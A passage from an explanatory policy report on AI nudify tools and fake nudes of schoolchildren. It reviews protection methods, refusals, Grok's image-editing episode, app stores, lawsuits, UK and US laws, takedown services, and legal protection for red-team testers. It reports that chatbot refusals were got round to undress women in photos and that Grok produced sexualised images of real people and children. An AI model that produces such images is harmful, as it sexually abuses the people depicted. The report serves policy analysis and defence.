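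Schools can reduce this risk by not naming or demonstrating the tools. Pupils can learn without either that making a sexual picture of someone without consent is abuse, that forwarding it is too, and whom to tell. Silence at school does not keep children ignorant of these tools, because they already come across them through app stores, search engines and advertisements, according to Stanford HAI's *How Do We Protect Children in the Age of AI?* (2025). It also matters who gives the lesson. Wardle plans to have the school's police officer talk to students about the long-term legal consequences, which he describes as education and not a scare tactic. A talk like that may make pupils less willing to speak up, as the one in Nova Scotia seems to have done. A counsellor could instead start by saying that nobody will be in trouble for appearing in a fake or reporting one.

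Parents do need to know the names of AI apps. Wardle plans to tell them which ones are common, and the Radnor case suggests why this could help. The boy had spent $250 on a subscription, and his parents took his phone away. According to his messages, they knew about the money but not what the app did.

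## Can toolmakers and platforms stop the images being made or spread?

Before any girl at Radnor High School knew about the pictures, one company had accepted payment from the accused boy, and others had probably helped to host the tool and show it to him. Those companies could have stopped him earlier than a teacher or prosecutor.

### Protecting the photograph

Privacy settings do little against classmates. A private account keeps strangers from seeing a girl's photographs, but the boys in her class may be among her followers, and she has no control over a yearbook or somebody else's camera. Some schools in Australia and South Korea let pupils leave their photographs out of the yearbook, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, a study of the technologies behind these images (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). That removes one source of pictures, but it means leaving the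 girls at risk out of their own school's record.

Several research groups have tried to protect pictures by adding changes too small to see, which are meant to make later AI editing fail. In *BODYBENCH*, Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) tested four such methods against nudification. They generated pictures of 648 clothed adults who do not exist, since undressing real people for a test would repeat the abuse. They protected the pictures, had an AI model try to undress each person, and scored the results from 0 to 1, where 1 meant that no nudity appeared.

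One method scored 0.951, compared with 0.489 for unprotected pictures, but only when it had prepared for exactly the part of the picture that the AI model later altered. As the match got worse, its score fell to 0.739, then 0.457 and finally 0.283. People who post photographs can't know in advance which part someone will alter. The other three methods fell well short even under ideal conditions. The weakness had not shown up before because their developers had tested them mostly on harmless edits, such as a new background.

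A girl who relied on one of these methods would feel safer than she was. Even a perfect method would not protect pictures already online.

### Refusing to make the picture

A company can program its software to refuse any request to undress a real person. This protects minors better than a rule that covers only minors, because the software does not have to estimate anyone's age from a photograph. Under the narrower rule, a 17-year-old who looks 19 would have no protection.

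Refusals fail fairly often, however. *Wired* found that people had used two leading chatbots besides Grok to strip women in photographs down to bikinis. Some developers also try to remove nudity or children from the pictures they train a model on, hoping the model then cannot combine the two. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) describes early results from a team that includes the computer scientist Elissa Redmiles. Even after the team filtered out about 94 per cent of the training pictures of a concept such as children, the model could still produce a child wearing glasses. Developers therefore also need to block requests and check finished pictures.

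Age checks on users are a weaker control. They might keep a 14-year-old away from a tool, unless he borrows an adult's account, but they don't stop an 18-year-old in the same school or protect victims who never used the tool, like the girls in Almendralejo. Jiao and colleagues conclude from that case that the control has to apply to what the software will produce, for example by verifying that the person shown has agreed. In their collection of 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children, harm occurred most often alongside misuse, weak governance or a poor choice of setting, and less often alongside a defect in the model.

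An age check would also be the wrong rule for a nudify tool, because an adult has no more right than a boy to make a fake nude of someone without her consent. The makers of these tools have no reason to refuse anyone, so any pressure to do so has to come from outside.

### Grok and the limits that followed

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X, where users can make public requests and get answers in the same conversation. After xAI introduced picture editing in December 2025, users began asking Grok to edit pictures of women to put them in bikinis or remove their clothes. The altered pictures appeared directly under the posts. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that this merged making a picture and publishing it into one act. By one estimate, Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days,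 including 23,000 of children.

On 9 January 2026 X restricted the feature in its replies to paying subscribers, but Ding and colleagues note that free users could still reach the same model in other ways. X later blocked such edits in countries where they are illegal, according to *UK Govt to criminalise ‘disgusting’ AI-generated nudes*, by the Christian Institute, a British campaign group. By then Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had opened an investigation that could end in a fine of £18 million or more. The European Commission also opened an investigation. NBC News reported in April that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) reports that the British government also brought into force an offence, pending since the previous summer, of creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent.

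Fontana and colleagues measured how often Grok still produced sexualised images of real people without their consent after the limits were introduced. Between 19 February and 27 March they collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok and examined 50,041 in which it had produced an image. Using an AI model and human checks, they estimated that about 3 per cent, or roughly 1,500, had produced such an image. Some of these images showed revealing outfits rather than nudity. Private individuals made up 22.7 per cent of the people targeted.

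The limits probably helped a good deal. Qiwei and colleagues cite audits from January in which more than half of the requests to edit pictures of people were attempts to undress them. The comparison with the later study is rough, because the audits counted requests and the study counted finished pictures of every kind. Users may also have lost interest as news coverage faded. Still, 3 per cent is high for a service that had already promised to stop, and the rate persisted throughout the five-week study.

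Police have arrested several people for using Grok to make abuse images of children, in some cases after X reported them, according to a July 2026 article by the technology writer Mike Masnick. Such arrests are easier when people use Grok publicly, because X has both the request and the result. People who say Grok produced images of them without consent are suing xAI, and xAI has sued a user.

### The route to a nudify tool

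A boy has to find a nudify tool, open it and usually pay for it. Large, well-known companies provide much of what he needs to do so. Ding and colleagues compiled the findings in the table from journalists, researchers and officials.

| Point on the route | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| App stores | 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress a person in a photograph, in 2026 |
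| Search | On Google, Yahoo and Bing, each of three relevant searches led to a nudify tool within the first 20 results |
| Advertising | Thousands of adverts for nudify tools on Instagram |
| Hosting and delivery | Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 of 85 nudify sites |
| Signing in | 53 of the same 85 sites let users sign in through Google |
| Payment | Sellers displayed the logos of major payment companies |

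The 102 apps had been downloaded more than 705 million times in total. Many were probably ordinary photo editors that could also undress people in photos, so the figure doesn't show how many users did that. Apple and Google removed dozens of the apps after press coverage, which suggests the companies could have found them earlier. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked search companies to steer users away from such tools, and asked payment companies to stop serving the sellers.

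App stores are probably the most useful place to stop schoolboys making fake nudes. In Thorn's first survey, 70 per cent of people who had made them had got an app from a store. If the stores removed every such app and half of those users found another route, about a third fewer people would make fake nudes. Thorn's sample of makers was far too small for a forecast, but the example shows that a control can do a lot of good even if many users get round it.

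Payment and hosting matter because a nudify business needs both. Indicator's audit of the 85 sites estimated the industry's revenue at more than $36 million. A 14-year-old boy often depends on a parent's card, so a refused payment may stop him, although some sellers also accept cryptocurrency.

Action against one host can also move users somewhere else. After Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018, many members joined a specialised site that eventually had more than 650,000 users. That site closed in May 2025 when a service provider withdrew and the operators lost their data. In April 2025, a large site for sharing AI models banned models built to imitate real people, and users copied more than 5,000 of them to another site. Even so, *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) treats the ban as evidence that a host can act effectively. Its analysis of 282,154 comments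 on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and 78,308 submissions to Reddit found that many of the people involved knew about the laws but were not worried by them.

### San Francisco's lawsuit and Meta's

In August 2024 the San Francisco city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify sites that had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By mid-2025 Chiu's office reported that ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000 and stop.

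This is a real but limited result for a single city. A site that blocks only visitors from California is still open to a boy in Pennsylvania. Indicator's audit, published the same summer, still found 85 nudify sites. The city had to identify and sue each operator, and an operator can start a new site with little more than a new name.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued a Hong Kong company in June 2025 for repeatedly getting round its checks to advertise nudify apps. Meta said such advertisers used harmless-looking pictures to avoid detection and created new web addresses to replace those it blocked. It had also begun sharing the addresses it found with other technology companies, and passed on more than 3,800 in about two and a half months. The sharing may do more good than the lawsuit, because an address blocked only by Meta can still appear in a search engine or an app. But Meta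 had sold the adverts, and journalists had been documenting them for months. Checking who advertisers are before selling them adverts would be simpler than suing them afterwards.

### Banning the tools

Britain now bans nudify tools. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply something for use in generating fake intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person would think that the defendant had done so. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and managers who agreed to the offence are liable along with their company.

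A defendant who proves that he took "all reasonable steps" to prevent images made without consent has a defence. This gives makers of general image tools a reason to install good safeguards, but makers of nudify sites will rarely be able to use the defence. A hosting company is exempt if it did not know what it was storing and removed it promptly once it knew, so a host that ignores a complaint risks losing the exemption.

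A separate offence covers tools made or adapted to produce sexual images of children, and carries a maximum sentence of five years. The text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still listed it as not yet in force after the nudify ban had started. The offence targets people who adapt a model for this purpose, not ordinary AI developers, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

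The nudify ban has no exemption for minors. As the section is worded, a 15-year-old who sends a friend a nudify program would be supplying it. Someone sentenced to at least 12 months for this offence may have to register as a sex offender. A court would be unlikely to sentence a teenager to that long, but the sexting cases show why legislators should not rely on prosecutors to hold back.

The ban is too new for there to be evidence of its effect. The Home Office published its police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October. The offence covers British people and companies that act abroad, but foreign operators are harder to reach. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that anonymity, slow access to platform data and national borders have all hindered investigations of Grok pictures.

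American states mostly punish users. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and found that only five explicitly dealt with technology companies. Tennessee bans tools designed to make such images, so it can act against a nudify tool before anyone has used it. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the developer of a tool that somebody has used to make such images, if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards, so its law can also reach general-purpose tools. A state would do well to have both rules.

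In May 2026 Minnesota went further, with a law that prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website or program from allowing users to nudify a picture with it. xAI sued in July to block the law. Masnick thinks people should shun nudify apps, but he called the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. He seems partly right, because the law applies to any program that can be misused this way, not only to tools built for it. A defence like Britain's, for companies that took reasonable steps, would fix much of this problem.

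### Models that anyone can download

None of these controls works well against a model that people run on their own computers. Developers release some image models for anyone to download, and they cannot withdraw the copies or block requests made to them.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identified 24,105 sexual fakes of real people in posts collected from a 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026. One family of downloadable models produced 42.7 per cent of the images, and another model produced 66.5 per cent of the videos. Together they account for about half of all the fakes. These shares are approximate because they depend on software that estimates which model made a picture.

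People who were not celebrities made up 55.8 per cent of the targets, compared with 4.7 per cent in earlier research. The increase is partly because the main site in the earlier studies allowed only celebrities. The researchers' software for recognising celebrities was also wrong in 12 of 100 test pictures. But requests on the board for ordinary people outnumbered those for celebrities by almost three to one.

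These findings apply less to schools than they first seem to, because running such a model takes some skill and a powerful computer, while most of the school cases seem to involve ready-made apps. Medeiros and colleagues found the same division between 4chan and Reddit. The downloadable model mentioned most on 4chan came up 1,049 times there and 18 times on Reddit, where users promoted 54 commercial nudify tools. Stronger controls on commercial tools could therefore prevent many school cases but have almost no effect on 4chan.

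The two groups can still meet, because a boy with no technical skill can post a classmate's picture on a board and ask a stranger to make the image. Doing so also gives her photograph to people who trade in such material. A small number of people produce much of what appears there, and the most active one made 780 of the items. Identifying a few of these people might let police achieve more than another general warning to users would.

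### Warnings when somebody sends a picture

A phone can detect that a picture probably shows nudity and warn the user before they open or send it. The detection works on both real and AI-made nudes because it depends only on what the picture shows.

Phone makers did not offer nudity warnings during the years when sexting prosecutions were in the news. Florida police investigated A.H. over pictures she took in 2004, and Apple did not introduce the warnings for children's accounts until the end of 2021. At first parents had to switch them on, but in 2023 Apple made them the default for children under 13. Instagram announced in 2024 that it would blur nude pictures in teenagers' messages by default and warn people who were about to send or forward one.

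The only published measure of the effect seems to be Meta's own. In July 2025 it reported that people who saw the warning decided against forwarding a suspected nude about 45 per cent of the time. It also reported that more than 40 per cent of the blurred pictures users received stayed blurred, and that 99 per cent of users left the feature on.

The 45 per cent figure is encouraging, but some of those people would have changed their minds anyway, and others may have sent a screenshot through another app. The figure also includes adults. Meta could measure the effect by showing the warning to a random half of users and comparing how many in each half forwarded the picture, although this would leave some teenagers unprotected during the test. Even if the true effect were a third of that size, the warning would prevent about one forward in seven, at almost no cost. None of the sexting laws has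 evidence that good. A boy sees the warning when he is about to share the picture, while he may have heard the police officer's talk a year earlier.

The British government wants to replace warnings with a block. In September 2026, after three months of talks with Apple and Google, it announced that it would prepare a law to make it impossible for anyone under 18 to take, view or send a nude image on a device. The filter would be on by default, and adults would have to prove their age to switch it off, according to *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026), a press release from the culture ministry (DCMS). Ministers said they might drop the plan if companies acted on their own.

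Such a block would stop many self-produced images, and therefore many leaks. It would also stop a boy from seeing a fake nude on his own phone, even if a foreign site had made it. He could still use an adult's phone or a computer, unless the law covered those too. The block would treat a 17-year-old couple, who can lawfully have sex in Britain, as if they were being groomed. But blocking a picture doesn't put anyone on a police file, so it is a much milder way to enforce the same rule than prosecution was.

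### Getting a picture taken down

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children has run a free service for minors since 2023. A girl selects the picture on her own device, which turns it into a digital fingerprint, a string of characters calculated from the file. Only the fingerprint leaves her device, and she doesn't have to give her name. Participating companies then look for pictures that match the fingerprint and can remove them.

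The service works better for a leaked photograph than for a fake. A girl needs a copy of the image to make its fingerprint. If she took the picture herself, she usually still has it, but if it is an AI-made nude, she may only have heard about it from classmates. Asking for a copy spreads the picture further. Each new fake has its own fingerprint, so removing one does not stop the next. Matching also cannot find images on the platforms of companies that do not take part, or in messages that only the sender and recipient can read.

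In Britain, a similar service called Report Remove received 394 reports of sexual extortion in 2025, up from 19 in 2022, according to the same press release. The rise is probably due partly to more blackmail and partly to greater awareness of the service.

Since May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has also required American websites and apps that host users' content to remove an intimate picture, along with known copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this requirement and sent warning letters to a dozen websites that month. According to the agency's advice in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), victims can report a platform that misses the deadline.

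Platforms needed a legal deadline. In a 2024 experiment that Fontana and colleagues cite, researchers reported nude pictures on X as non-consensual, and X removed none of them in three weeks. When the researchers made copyright complaints instead, X removed the pictures quickly. American copyright law already gave platforms a strong reason to act on complaints, while the law on intimate pictures did not. Repeating the experiment now would be the simplest test of whether the new duty works.

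Pictures can spread through a school well before the forty-eight hours are up. In Lafourche Parish, they went round a bus in one afternoon. A girl requesting removal also has to say where the picture is, which she cannot do if it is in a group chat she does not belong to. The duty will help most with pictures on public sites, where strangers could otherwise find them for years. There is little evidence so far that the act has reduced the supply. Fontana and colleagues cite a study by Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), which found that new American regulation did not reduce activity on three forums where people make such images.

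### Costs to privacy and lawful speech

The removal duty could lead platforms to remove lawful pictures. A platform can face a penalty for ignoring a valid request, but it is protected from being sued if it removes a lawful picture in good faith. The act gives the person who posted the picture no right of appeal. A small site without lawyers will probably delete a picture before checking the complaint, even when someone files a false one about a news photograph or a rival's advert.

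A different law in Britain shows how this can happen. IBTimes UK's *Sex Workers Blast UK Government's 'Diabolical' New Porn Ban* (2026) reports that platforms removed large amounts of material by adult creators after new rules on pornography in 2026, and that the creators feared consensual work was being caught. The 48-hour rule seems justified for pictures of minors, because wrongly removing a picture does little harm compared with wrongly refusing to remove one. For pictures of adults, the two harms are closer in size.

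Automatic scanning can also flag innocent pictures. In 2021 a San Francisco father photographed his small son's infected groin for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the picture as abuse. Google closed his account, although police cleared him. The mistake was so damaging because the system reported him. A warning that appears only on the user's own phone can also be wrong about a medical picture, but the user can dismiss it and nobody else finds out. Teenagers should have these warnings, and companies should report users to the police only on stronger evidence than a single possible nude.

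Compulsory scanning could even damage prosecutions. The US Constitution generally requires the government to get a warrant for a search, but a company that chooses to check its own service does not need one. If the government forces the company to check, a court may treat this as a government search and throw out the evidence. Pfefferkorn argued in Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn* (2025) that the FTC had created this problem in its settlement with a large pornography company accused of doing too little to block abuse material. Cases like the one in Parker County, Texas, which began with a report from TikTok, depend on such evidence. Requiring a platform to remove a picture that a victim has reported does not carry the same risk, because nobody has to search private accounts to find it.

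Age checks also burden adults. Under the British plan, every adult who wanted to take or receive a nude picture would have to prove their age, probably with an identity document or a face scan. Blocking image tools from undressing real people requires no age checks, and it protects adults too.

### The legal risk of testing safeguards

To find out whether its image model can produce sexual images of children, a company would normally have people try to make it do so, a method called red teaming. In the United States, a successful test may produce illegal material. Mithani reports that no federal protection exists for companies or researchers who do this testing. An engineer at Thorn said the organisation would do more of it if the law were clearer. Arkansas exempts such tests from its own law, but the exemption does not protect testers from federal charges.

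Pfefferkorn recommends that Congress pass a narrow exemption for testers. The Justice Department could also promise not to prosecute them, as it did for security researchers in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw the promise. The main danger is that an abuser might claim to be a tester. Pfefferkorn would limit the protection to people whom a company employs or has under contract. Requiring testers to record each test and delete the results would also make it harder for an abuser to pose as one.

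UK ministers can approve AI developers and charities as testers in advance, according to the government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The power also covers tests for intimate images made without consent, the Home Office minister explained in a letter, *Crime and Policing Bill* (Hanson, 2025). Approving testers in advance makes it harder for an abuser to use the exemption, but small developers and independent researchers may wait a long time for approval.

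The lack of an American exemption does not excuse a company that has done no testing. Qiwei and colleagues used only invented adults in their test, and any developer can run the same kind of test before releasing an image tool.
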